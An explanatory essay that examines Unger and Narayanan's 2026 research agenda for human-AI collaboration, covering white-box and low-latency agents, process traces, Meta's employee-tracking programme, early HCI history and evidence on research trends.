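# "Steering AI Beyond Automation": the October 2026 research agenda and the evidence for it

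## The essay, its authors and its central claim

The economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published the essay *Steering AI Beyond Automation: A Research Agenda and Plan for Action* on 14 October 2026 in the online newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. They open by asking to what extent the project of artificial intelligence (AI) is to automate human labour. They say most of Silicon Valley would answer "almost entirely", and would consider the project finished when it produced artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do on its own everything a person can do. Unger and Narayanan think that AI, like any other technology, can develop in more than one direction, and that researchers neglect the directions in which people and AI systems work together.

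Economists had already complained about excessive automation. Unger and Narayanan add the engineering argument that people who design an AI system for collaboration have to solve problems that designers of an autonomous system can ignore. The essay is therefore part diagnosis and part programme, and the two parts need different evidence. Counts of research papers, experiments and employment records can support or contradict the diagnosis, because it concerns the present. The programme concerns systems that researchers have yet to develop, so a few early prototypes are about the best test available.

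### The authors

Unger is a postdoctoral fellow at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. His main field is macroeconomics, in particular how advances such as the IT revolution bear on productivity growth, industrial concentration and the business cycle. He has a doctorate in economics from Harvard and a law degree from Yale. Narayanan leads a team at Princeton University that evaluates AI systems, work he described in July 2026 in a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*

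Sayash Kapoor, who produces the newsletter with Narayanan, did not write this essay. Readers tend to conflate it with the 2025 work that gave the newsletter its name, which Kapoor and Narayanan wrote without Unger.

### The "normal technology" framework

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University on 15 April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They also reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology's own logic determines its effects on society. They offer the phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat AI, though a reader can accept the description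 and still doubt the prediction.

The framework's central distinction is between what AI can do and what people do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use the methods) and adoption (the decision to use the products), which is followed by diffusion (the products' spread). The legal review site Jotwell gives an example from legal research. Building the next version of a large language model is invention, using the model to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to take up the tool in large numbers is diffusion.

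In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan splits the process into four stages and pairs each with a different kind of measurement. Benchmarks measure a model's capabilities. Uplift studies, which are experiments on how much a tool helps its users, measure products. Surveys measure early adoption, and economic indicators measure the last stage, in which organisations, business models and laws adapt. A record benchmark score is therefore weak evidence about jobs, and effects on them have to be studied at the later stages.

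Each stage can move only so fast. Companies have to build usable products, workers have to learn them, and managers and regulators have to change how work is organised, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades. Their favourite precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced steam engines with electric generators and gained little. The gains came when they rearranged the whole factory around portable power, which took forty years by Narayanan's estimate in the keynote.

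Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* in September 2025, when they renamed their newsletter, previously called *AI Snake Oil*. They argue that people feel the benefits and harms of AI when it is deployed, and that a long causal chain separates deployment from the laboratory, giving individuals, firms and governments many chances to change the outcome. They expect gradual effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a new model's performance neither refutes nor vindicates them. This makes the framework harder to test, since only evidence from deployment really counts against it. They accept that agents which cross certain thresholds of capability would challenge the thesis much more severely.

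The main opposing view is that AI will soon take over AI research and improve fast enough to overcome the later obstacles. The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, pressed Narayanan and Kapoor on this point. They reply that the bottlenecks lie outside the AI system, so an AI does not remove them by improving its own design. If they are wrong, an agenda for human-AI collaboration may soon become obsolete.

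Narayanan and Kapoor have since applied the framework to software engineering, the occupation where AI has advanced furthest. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (June 2026), they argue against the idea that mass replacement follows once AI crosses some threshold of ability. The Carnegie Endowment's April 2026 map of the debate over AI and jobs places them, along with the economist Daron Acemoglu, in a group it calls "the patient", separate from "the excited" and "the alarmed".

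In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers to worry less about how fast AI capabilities develop and to concentrate on deployment. In the October 2026 essay, Unger and Narayanan want to intervene earlier, in the data that companies train on and the standards researchers use to judge a system. The two positions are compatible if speed and direction are separate matters, since one can be relaxed about how fast capability grows and still care what kind of capability it is. But the change gives research a larger role, because a hospital or law firm that wants its staff to work closely with AI cannot achieve this through good management alone if staff cannot see how any product on the market reaches its results.

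### Tasks, automation and augmentation in a radiologist's job

Economists who study automation usually use the task model, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks, each done by either a person or a machine. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at the same Stanford lab as Unger, gives an example in *The Turing Trap* (2022). He writes that AI may read mammograms better than a human radiologist, but that a standard database of occupations lists twenty-six other tasks for the job, including comforting a worried patient and agreeing on a care plan with other doctors.

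In this model, automation is technology that takes over a task a person used to do. If a hospital has software read mammograms and no doctor looks at them, the software has automated that task. Augmentation is technology that makes people more productive or more capable at the tasks they keep. Software that points out a faint shadow on a scan and leaves the radiologist to judge it is augmentation.

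An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. A radiology agent, for example, would fetch the patient's earlier scans from the archive, compare them with the new one, check the current guidelines, draft a report and propose a date for the next appointment. A program that only takes in one image and returns a probability of cancer is not an agent. An agent consists of an AI model and a scaffold, which a May 2026 post in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter defines as the layer of code, prompts and tools that lets a model act autonomously, with memory and access to its surroundings.

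Under that definition, the agent could either replace the radiologist or help. The economist David Autor and the Google executive James Manyika illustrate the difference with an older tool in The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025). When CheXpert, a system for reading chest X-rays, disagreed with the radiologist, the doctor could only accept the software's statistical best guess or overrule it. Autor and Manyika suggest that if the system had been built for discussion, the two might have reached a third diagnosis that neither had considered. They consider CheXpert an automation tool by design, even though a doctor could overrule it.

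The line between automation and augmentation is less clear than the definitions suggest. If software takes over the routine scans and the radiologist spends the free hours with patients, the task has been automated, but the change to the job looks a lot like augmentation, since one doctor now serves more people or serves them better. Anyone who reports that some share of AI use is "automation" has to say whether they are counting tasks or jobs, because two careful people could otherwise classify the same hospital differently.

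Brynjolfsson argues that the distinction matters because workers lose bargaining power when AI replicates what they already do, and more of the gains go to the owners of the machines. If AI instead extends what workers can do, they remain indispensable and can insist on a share of the gains.

### What the essay contains and what it concedes

Unger and Narayanan begin with the research agenda, which consists of four technical problems. The first two are building "white-box" agents, which show people their sources and intermediate work, and building agents fast enough for real-time interaction. The essay then covers the motivation for the project, a brief history of the ideas behind it, current debates in economics and policy, and a plan for steering AI from the bottom up, through markets. Unger and Narayanan blame the tilt toward automation partly on economic incentives and partly on the intellectual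 culture of computer science, including what universities teach.

"Steering AI Beyond Automation" concedes that automation is clearly good sometimes, and that some of the people who fight it do so out of narrow short-term self-interest, at a cost to everyone else. It calls its own technical directions "tentative and experimental". It describes its view as a minority position, poorly understood and disorganised, and admits that computer science has no systematic programme for it. It also mentions in passing that companies are already racing to record how professionals work, and that the records that could train a collaborative agent could equally train a replacement. This last concession seems to me to deserve more than a passing mention in any reading of the plan.

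### Five claims that evidence can test

The argument consists of five claims, and some could be true while others are false. For example, AI's direction might be open to choice, but the present lean toward automation might still be the right choice. If collaboration needs no research of its own, there is no reason for the agenda, even if the other claims are true.

1. The direction of AI is a choice. Unger and Narayanan deny that AI has a "deep internal logic that favors automation". For the alternative they link to Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, who judge AI's potential as a collaborator to be "currently underexploited" and blame misaligned incentives, path dependence and a pro-automation ideology. The claim would be in trouble if collaborative designs kept losing to autonomous ones even where firms had good reason to prefer collaboration.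 The agreement between the two groups is also weaker support than it looks. In a passage that appears in Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026), Acemoglu and his co-authors argue that AI is less trustworthy than conventional software when it acts alone and more valuable as a collaborator, and there they cite Narayanan and Kapoor.

2. AI research leans toward automation. The essay's link here goes to a position paper by Wang, Yang and colleagues, *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*. They describe a field that builds ever harder benchmarks, scaffolds for full autonomy and training environments that reinforce both. But they write about coding agents only, and Unger and Narayanan write about AI research in general. Establishing a lean across the field takes a count of papers across the field. Establishing that the lean is excessive, as Unger and Narayanan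 also hold, takes evidence about what the neglected work would have yielded.

3. Attempts to automate all human labour are unpromising. Unger and Narayanan say this of "some of the maximalist attempts", on technical and economic grounds, and link to Brynjolfsson. His technical ground is that whole jobs resist automation: in work with two colleagues he found no occupation, out of 950, in which machine learning could do every task. That result predates today's agents and says little about them. His economic ground has aged better. Had somebody automated every task in ancient Greece, he argues, the Greeks would have had endless leisure, clay pots and bloodletting, because most of the value in a modern economy comes from goods that did not exist then. This is a good argument against merely copying existing work. It does not obviously touch an AI that can also invent the new goods, which is what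 the people who pursue full automation say they are after.

4. Collaboration poses different technical problems. The rival hypothesis is simple: a more capable autonomous system is also a better partner, so researchers can improve the first and get the second free. Wang and colleagues offer one piece of evidence against it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, agents' successful fixes are consistently longer than the reference fixes, and so harder for a person to check. A benchmark that records only success or failure misses that cost. Whether the pattern extends beyond code is a matter for experiments that measure people and AI together.

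5. Some businesses are turning away from full automation after disappointments. Unger and Narayanan speak of a "small but growing number" and cite nothing for it where they introduce it. A handful of anecdotes would satisfy "small", but "growing" requires figures from more than one date. The motive matters too. A firm that found collaboration more profitable supports the essay's case, whereas a firm that shelved a failed automation project until better models arrive does not, and from the outside the two may look the same for a year or more.

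## The technical problems the agenda sets

Unger and Narayanan describe four technical problems that they expect an automation programme to ignore or treat as minor. The problems are their answer to the view that a more capable autonomous agent is automatically a better partner, which would make separate research on collaboration unnecessary. The paragraphs below cover only the first two, white-box agents and fast agents.

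Narayanan had made a shorter version of the case in his July keynote. In the transcript that AI as Normal Technology published, he complains that the industry does not treat automation agents and collaboration agents differently. He says developers build one agent and, when they want automation, run it in "headless mode", with no person operating it. He thinks the two uses need different scaffolds and different post-training, the late stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. One of his reasons is that an agent running a business process has to do the same thing every time, whereas someone who wants help with creative writing is better off with an unpredictable one. Autor and Manyika argued in The Atlantic that a tool cannot automate and collaborate in the same task at the same time. They added that failed automation tools make bad collaboration tools, because they interfere with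 the expert who has to step in.

### Why agents are black boxes

Unger and Narayanan call an agent a black box when developers judge it on its final output. The user generally does not see the intermediate steps. If the user does see them, they may make no sense, because the agent approached the task so differently from a person. Developers also have not trained the agent to make those steps good, since the steps do not count towards its score.

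Developers judge an agent's output because doing so costs little. A program can check whether code passes its tests without an expert reading it. To score how the agent worked, developers have to decide what a good process looks like and then pay people who can recognise one. Narayanan says in the keynote that benchmarks spare the field a lot of slow peer review, but that researchers now work mainly on what benchmarks can measure. Training on output has the same bias. A model rewarded for correct answers learns whatever steps lead to them, and nothing in the training favours steps that a lawyer or a doctor could follow.

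Output scores also miss some failures that users care about. Moore (2026), in *Journal Club*, summarises a study of such failures by researchers at Georgia Tech and Microsoft. They analysed 163,487 Reddit posts, identified 6,623 reports of agents failing and surveyed 73 experienced users. They mainly argue that an agent can complete a task and still violate the user's expectations about how to do it. People post on Reddit when they have something to complain about, so the counts don't show how often agents fail.

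Unger and Narayanan give a more specific reason for the black box: developers lack process traces, which are records of the steps and revisions by which people made a piece of work. A model trained only on a thousand finished Renaissance paintings may produce a new painting in a similar style, but it will not be able to explain how to make one step by step, because its training data didn't include those steps.

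The example suits an image generator better than an agent. An agent that reviews a contract opens files, runs searches and writes drafts, so it leaves a trace whether or not it was trained on human ones. Developers can also require it to give a reason before each action. But without human traces to learn from, its steps may not resemble the way a competent person works, and that resemblance would make them easy to follow. The lack of human traces therefore explains why an agent's steps are strange, but not why they are hidden, which is a product decision, or why good steps go unrewarded, which is a training decision. Developers of coding agents have had more process data than anyone else, yet Wang and colleagues found that the agents' repairs are harder to check than the reference repairs.

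### What a white-box agent would show

The essay calls an agent white-box if it reveals its sources, assumptions, methods, uncertainties and "process artifacts", such as the notes and drafts it makes as it works. Unger and Narayanan want this mainly so that people can see the intermediate steps and work on them directly, rather than wait for the result and then accept or reject it.

Other researchers had reached a similar idea by a different route. *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure* (2025) sets out a framework for human-agent systems that makes the process of work "explicit, inspectable, and adaptable". Adaptability is the hardest of these to achieve. Plenty of software keeps a log that users can inspect, but editing the log doesn't change the work it records.

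The term "white box agent" is also older than the essay. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, separated two projects that are easy to confuse. One is to build an agent that works by steps a person can follow. The other is to fit a simpler, readable model to the behaviour of an existing black box. The more faithfully the readable model copies the black box, the worse it is likely to do at the underlying task, and vice versa. Bewley thought this trade-off was worse for agents, because they act in an environment that keeps changing.

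Bewley's paper predates today's agents, but they have a version of the same problem. A language model can write a tidy account of steps it did not take. A person who corrects an assumption in such an account edits the text without changing the work. A simple check, at least in principle, is to change one of the displayed assumptions and see whether the result changes as it should.

### An illustration: one contract, two agents

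The following case is invented. A company's lawyer asks an agent to review a supplier's forty-page contract against company policy.

The black-box agent returns a marked-up contract, with six clauses changed, and a one-page summary. It has left alone a clause that caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, and the lawyer cannot tell whether the agent judged the cap acceptable or missed it. She can trust the result, reread all forty pages herself, or write a longer instruction and rerun the whole review.

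The white-box agent makes the same six changes at first, but the lawyer can also see how it arrived at them.

| What the agent shows | In this review | What the lawyer does |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The company's contract policy, 2023 edition | Supplies the 2026 edition |
| Assumption | The contract is worth $200,000 a year, according to the order form | Corrects it to $2 million, because she knows of further orders |
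| Method | Compares each clause with the policy separately | Asks it to read the liability and insurance clauses together |
| Uncertainty | Does the cap apply to data breaches? | Puts the question to the supplier |
| Draft | Six changes, with a reason for each | Drops one that this supplier never accepts |

The cap, which was acceptable for a small contract under the old policy, is not acceptable for a large one under the new policy, so the agent proposes a seventh change when it redoes the affected clauses. The black-box agent had relied on the same outdated policy and wrong figure, and nothing in its output revealed either error.

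Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, distinguish three ways people oversee agents: auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering it. The lawyer can only audit the black-box agent's work, and she lacks the materials to do that well. She can steer the white-box agent, and if it shows each step as it happens, she can catch the old policy in the first minute.

Reading the agent's record of its work takes her time, and if the record is as long as the contract, she might as well have read the contract. Yocco (2026), in *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)*, looks for a design between the black box and the "data dump", and advises designers to map the points where an agent makes a decision and show users the ones that matter. In the invented review, the edition of the policy and the value of the contract mattered most. Mentioning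 both on page 31 of a log would not have helped her, even if the log disclosed everything.

The lawyer spotted the old policy because she already knew about the new one. Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that long use of AI systems erodes the abilities people need to oversee them, and that current agent designs make oversight harder still. Passi wants designs that exercise the overseer's judgement as well as inform it. A white-box agent does not automatically do this, because a junior lawyer who has only ever corrected an agent's table may not notice a missing row. The lawyer example is invented, so user studies are needed to measure how much visible working steps help real users.

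### Why software has traces and law does not

Unger and Narayanan think coding agents got ahead partly because of a historical accident. Programmers had put a huge number of code repositories online, free for anyone to study, and these contain traces of how people built the software. They record far more of the work than other professions have on record, though not "every step", as the essay puts it. A typical repository keeps each saved version, its author and often a comment on the reason for the change, but it has no record of the time spent on ideas that did not work.

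Law, medicine and many sciences have no comparable public record. Courts publish judgments and journals publish papers, which are the finished paintings in the essay's terms. Drafts, discarded diagnoses and the phone call that changed a negotiator's mind stay in private files, if anyone wrote them down. Many of those files are confidential for good reason. Narayanan's keynote lists the tacit knowledge of professions such as medicine and law among the barriers to AI's economic effects.

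Even a complete record would have to be used carefully. *Human Agent Framework* (2025) points out that professional work rarely follows predefined steps, because goals shift and new constraints emerge. A trace of one negotiation records what made sense in that negotiation. An agent that learned the steps without the reasons for them would still be wrong, even if people could follow what it was doing.

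Software's own record may also be less secure than the essay implies. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when agents assemble programs from open-source parts and the people using them no longer read the documentation, report bugs or deal with the maintainers. In the model, this makes software cheaper to produce but weakens the engagement between users and maintainers. The paper's title is stronger than an economic model can support. But Learner reports in *Someone Else's Code*, for the FT Weekend Magazine, that coding agents are already overwhelming open-source maintainers. If maintainers give up, or if agents write most of what enters the repositories, future developers will have fewer human traces to learn from in software, the one field that had plenty of them.

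### A world without source code

The essay's main argument for white-box agents is a thought experiment about software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that people can hardly read. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world in which open-source software never existed, so developers had no public source code to train on and trained coding agents to produce binaries directly. An engineer there can run the program to see whether it works, but cannot open it and change a line. Unger and Narayanan think engineers would find such agents dystopian, and that the agents would replace engineers, whereas real coding agents amplify what engineers can do. On this view, lawyers and doctors are now in roughly the same position as the imagined engineers, and the agenda amounts to giving them the equivalent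 of source code.

This is a conjecture about how engineers would feel, and it is less convincing where engineers no longer read most of the code their agents write. An engineer who works this way describes what she wants, runs the result and judges it by its behaviour. On most days it would make little difference to her if the source code were a binary. Crooked Timber (2026) discusses a definition of opacity on which a process is opaque to the person responsible if she cannot survey its steps in time. Code that arrives faster than she can read it is opaque in this sense, even if each line is clear.

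Unread code can still be read, though, which helps a lot when something breaks. The engineer, or a colleague who has never seen the program, can open the file, find the faulty line, see when it changed and undo the change. Most of this used to be impossible with a binary, but FOSS Force's *AI Is Open Source's Big Moment* (2026) argues that AI is making compiled code readable too, and that people who still rely on binaries being opaque are deluding themselves. The article concedes that nobody can yet do this at the scale of an enterprise Linux system. A good translation would weaken the thought experiment but not defeat it, because the translated code would not show who wrote the original, why, or what they had tried before.

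Narayanan's keynote contains material for a harder objection, although he does not use it that way. He describes how software engineers have moved up through layers of technology since the days of machine code. Each new layer raised productivity nearly tenfold, and the number of engineers grew by a factor of something like 10,000. Most of them stopped reading machine code long ago and did not feel replaced. A critic could therefore ask why unreadable output should be a disaster this time.

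The best reply is that engineers who use a compiler still write an exact text, one level up, and the compiler translates it predictably. A plain-English request to an agent leaves most of the program's behaviour undecided. If engineers stop reading source code, they will need some other exact level at which to state what a program must do and check that it does it, perhaps detailed specifications and tests. So the thought experiment is a good argument for keeping some level of the work legible, but a much weaker one for keeping all of it legible. In the keynote, Narayanan says engineers have to understand their code deeply enough to be accountable for what they release, which is a sensible standard. For the lawyer with the supplier's contract, a short list of sources and assumptions might meet that standard, and a full trace might not be worth her time.

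### The race to record people at work

If other professions lack public traces, companies can pay for them or record them. Unger and Narayanan describe a "quiet gold rush" among companies that exist to collect these traces, such as Mercor, and older technology companies that study their own employees, such as Meta.

Meta's programme began in April 2026. Drawing on a Reuters report, Roytburg (2026) wrote in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* that the company was installing software on its US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a designated list of apps and websites. A memo told staff they could improve the company's models just by doing their daily work. Meta said it was building agents to help people with everyday tasks, would use the data for nothing else and had safeguards for sensitive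 content. It was also preparing to cut as much as 20% of its workforce. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* pointed out that contractors who label data for Meta and other companies had long worked under similar surveillance, and that extending it to full-time staff was new.

In April the OECD's *Meta's Employee Monitoring for AI Training Sparks Privacy Concerns and Staff Protests* (2026) classed the programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, as a hazard, meaning that harm such as a privacy breach was plausible but nobody had reported any. By early June more than 1,500 people had signed a workers' petition, and Meta let employees pause the recording for up to thirty minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, as Toohey (2026), citing the BBC, reported in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. Later that month Meta paused the whole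 programme because it had left sensitive data visible to the entire company, according to Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, and Stan (2026), in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*. In mid-September Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported it as suspended. A month later, Unger and Narayanan cite Meta as a company "ruthlessly trying" to study its employees "the better to replace them", without mentioning the suspension. The purpose they ascribe to Meta is their own interpretation. The planned layoffs make it plausible, but the company's own statement contradicts it.

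Unger and Narayanan are right that such data could also help to make white-box agents, but only if the companies record the right things. Meta wanted examples of people using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, which teach an agent to operate a computer. A keystroke log would record that a lawyer deleted a clause, but not why. Roytburg reports that OpenAI, through the training-data firm Handshake AI, asked contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs. These are finished products, so, like the thousand Renaissance paintings, they don't show how the work was done.

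A white-box agent would need the reasons behind the steps, and a company can hardly learn those by silently observing workers. Somebody has to ask the lawyer why she deleted the clause, and she has to be willing to explain. Workers who suspect that they are training their replacements have a motive to explain badly or to sign a petition. The choice between replacement and collaboration therefore matters before anyone trains a model, because it affects which traces a company can collect.

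### Speed, conversation and delegation

The second problem the essay raises is latency, the delay between a person's input and the system's response. Unger and Narayanan compare an agent to someone who leaves the room to think for twenty minutes each time you ask him a question. They write that you are no longer having a conversation with him, and "at best maybe you're delegating to him". They want agents that work closer to the speed of human interaction.

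Delay has this effect because it makes trial and error slow. When an agent answers in seconds, a person can start with a vague request and work out what she wants by seeing what is wrong with the result. If every correction takes twenty minutes, she will try to think of everything in advance, write long instructions and go and do something else. When she returns, she judges a finished product, as people do with a black box. Yocco describes the same experience from the user's side, in which the agent gets a complex task and "vanishes for 30 seconds (or 30 minutes)".

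If the agent takes L minutes to respond and the person takes r minutes to read the response and reply, they can fit 60/(L + r) rounds into an hour. When r is one minute, a twenty-minute delay allows fewer than three rounds, and a ten-second delay allows about 51. If the response takes longer to read and r rises to five minutes, a ten-second delay allows fewer than twelve rounds, and an instant response would allow exactly twelve. Beyond a certain speed, the number of rounds is limited mainly by the person's time. The two problems are therefore in some tension, because a white-box agent gives people more to read.

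They can also help each other. A slow agent is easier to work with if the person can see what it is doing and stop it when it opens the wrong policy in the third minute. But she must also be able to change what it does, because speeding up an agent that nobody can redirect would only shorten the wait. *Human Agent Framework* criticizes current systems for making users either define a rigid workflow beforehand or watch the agent carry out its own.

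People can also work together without conversation. Colleagues send each other drafts and wait until the next day for comments, and most would call this collaboration. It works because the recipient can tell what the other person was trying to do. A long wait also matters less when the task is clear from the start or large enough that a human colleague would have needed a week. Speed matters most for work in which people discover what they want as they go along, such as design, writing and early research.

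Speed also seems the problem least likely to need a special programme, because companies that want to automate work have their own reasons to want faster agents. Narayanan says in the keynote that speed and efficiency are easy to verify, and that AI systems working on their own improvement might raise both greatly in the near term. It is much harder to verify whether a lawyer can follow an agent's reasoning, so the neglect that Unger and Narayanan describe is more likely to persist for white-box agents than for fast ones.

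## The historical record and the count of research papers

Unger and Narayanan blame the neglect of collaboration partly on money and partly on "deeper intellectual and cultural aspects of computer science as a field". They also say their alternative has deep roots in the discipline, above all in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. The early texts confirm those roots, but they are much weaker evidence of a culture that favours automation.

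### Two programmes from the start

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave artificial intelligence its name in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which requested funding for a two-month study by ten men. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans".

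The proposal doesn't describe anyone operating the machine, making requests of it or correcting it, but it doesn't mention replacing workers either. The closest it comes is a biographical note saying that Nathaniel Rochester of IBM had worked on getting machines to do tasks that only people could do before. The founders used human ability as their standard, but that isn't the same as wanting to automate jobs.

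Five years later, in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He had recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six experimenters' results to a common measure, then compared them in a few seconds. The record covered only Licklider himself, and he hoped he was not typical.

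Licklider distinguished this partnership from automation. In some large control systems, he wrote, the remaining operators mainly did whatever engineers had found infeasible to automate. He called these systems "semi-automatic" because their designers had aimed for full automation and fallen short. He also anticipated the essay's second problem, latency. A commander who used a computer of 1960 to direct a battle would formulate his problem today and see a programmer tomorrow. A week later the computer would spend five minutes assembling the program and 47 seconds computing the answer, and by then the battle would be over. Licklider conceded that a person who can think a problem through in advance doesn't need symbiosis. The essay draws roughly the same line between conversation and delegation.

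Licklider is an awkward precedent for the agenda in one respect. He accepted that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most things, and he saw symbiosis as an arrangement for the interim. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. That left about five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. On this view, collaboration is work for a transition of unknown length. People who expect AI to take over AI research soon could agree with all of this and say that the transition is nearly over.

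In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, examined how people reach their present effectiveness through tools, language, methods and training, and looked for ways to improve the whole combination. In the version he published a year later, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he defined augmentation as an increase in a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. His 1962 report describes an architect who works at a screen and stores the reasoning behind a building with its design, so that a colleague, a builder or the client can explore both. The stored reasoning is a process trace that people can use, and Engelbart described it 64 years before the essay.

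Engelbart's reception is some evidence of a hostile culture. In his *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*, he told Bush, who had run American wartime science, that for years he had met "almost nothing but negative reactions". But this is one man's account of the response to his own idea, and he added that the climate had changed and that he had worked on the programme almost full time for two years. The Air Force's research office also sponsored the 1962 report.

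Licklider did better still. In 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency set up a computing office, as a step towards a flexible system of military command, and made him its first director. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) describes how he put time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, at the centre of the office's research, and how his idea of a network of "thinking centers" helped lead to the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. The two programmes overlapped to some extent, since the same office also paid for a good deal of early AI research, and John McCarthy, whose name comes first on the Dartmouth proposal, was an early advocate of time-sharing.

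Engelbart's group went on to invent the computer mouse. The Doug Engelbart Institute complains in *Historic Firsts* that most of his awards honoured the technology, when his real aim was to help people solve problems together. The institute has an obvious interest in this view, but it may be partly right, since a field can adopt a man's inventions and ignore his research programme. Even so, computer science produced personal computing and the internet, so it did not neglect augmentation in its first decades. If it leans toward automation for cultural reasons, the lean must have developed later or be confined to AI research.

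### Disagreement within HCI

HCI researchers have long disagreed about agents. In 1997 Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab held a public debate about them. Shneiderman wanted software that people could predict and control. He defended direct manipulation, in which people see the objects they are working on, change them in quick, reversible steps and see the result at once. Maes defended software agents that learn a user's habits and act for the user without waiting for a command. She argued that computers by then held too much changing information, and had too many untrained users, for people to do everything by hand, and that agents would complement direct manipulation.

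Maes therefore defended delegation from inside the subfield that Unger and Narayanan regard as the home of their alternative. Shneiderman, for his part, accepted automation. In "Human-Centered AI" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2021), he rejected the idea that autonomous machines could replace human creativity and responsibility, but looked forward to "greater human control of ever-increasing automation". A white-box agent is more or less an attempt to satisfy both, since the user can delegate, as Maes wanted, and can see and change the steps, as Shneiderman wanted.

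The essay's closest forerunner is *How AI Fails Us*, which Divya Siddarth, Daron Acemoglu, Danielle Allen and four others published at Harvard in 2021. They argued that the dominant vision of AI treats intelligence as autonomous when it is social, rewards systems for replicating people, and concentrates power in an engineering elite. They asked researchers and funders to return to the tradition behind personal computers and the internet. Most of Unger and Narayanan's diagnosis already appears there, and their own contribution is the list of engineering problems. Acemoglu is also an author of the 2026 economics paper that Unger and Narayanan cite, so that paper and the Harvard essay are not independent evidence.

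### Money, belief and the curriculum

Acemoglu has since divided the blame in much the same way as Unger and Narayanan. His July 2026 essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, which the Chinese site Huxiu republished in translation, gives four causes for the industry's focus on automation. Two are economic: the big companies' existing business of selling software and advertising, and a concentrated market that keeps newcomers out. The other two are beliefs: an ideological fixation on AGI and a low opinion of human skill among technology leaders. Brynjolfsson, who calls the preoccupation with imitating people the "Turing trap", told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that technologists, managers and entrepreneurs all overemphasise automation. Both men are describing an industry and its leaders, whose beliefs may not have come from academic computer science.

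The evidence on teaching is thinner. Cristea (2026), in *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era*, reports on two international workshops in Singapore with teachers, practitioners and students. The white paper describes recent degrees as centred on practical software engineering, such as programming, debugging and testing, and proposes a shift toward system design and checking AI-generated work. None of this favours automation over augmentation, because a graduate who can program and debug can build either equally well. To show that curricula steer the field toward automation, a study would have to compare what students learn about evaluating systems with and without users, and then track what graduates build.

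### What researchers have counted

The position paper that Unger and Narayanan cite for the lean in research contains no count of papers. Wang and colleagues argue from examples that coding-agent research has "largely converged" on a single objective. They did not draw a sample or classify papers by a stated rule, so a reader cannot tell how many contrary examples they left out. They are well placed to judge, though, because two of them, John Yang and Karthik Narasimhan, helped create SWE-bench, the kind of benchmark they now think the field relies on too much.

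They did measure code. They took the successful repairs of 20 models on SWE-bench Verified, removed new files, tests and anything not written in Python, and divided the length of each repair by the length of the human one. For every model, over 15% of repairs were more than one and a half times as long as the human repair. The ratio rose with newer models over the second half of 2025 and had little to do with how many problems a model solved. Two smaller models then judged whether the code behaved differently. Both flagged a difference in 57% of the successful repairs, and in more than half of each model's.

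Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these differences may be harmless or even improvements, because the judges were told to treat the human repair as correct. The judges also had to choose at least one fault from a list when explaining why a repair was too long. The length ratios are more convincing because they don't depend on judges. They suggest that solving more problems does not by itself make a model's work easier to check, but they do not measure how researchers divide their time.

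Other counts show that research on people and AI together is sizable and active. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated review that updates itself, looked for peer-reviewed experiments that measured how people performed both with generative AI and alone. Its software agents kept 2,403 papers after screening titles and abstracts, and 420 of those after reading the full texts. The review excludes preprints, so the total with preprints is higher. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) covers the narrower topic of how people and agents adapt to each other. It found 77 papers, 42 of them from the previous two or three years.

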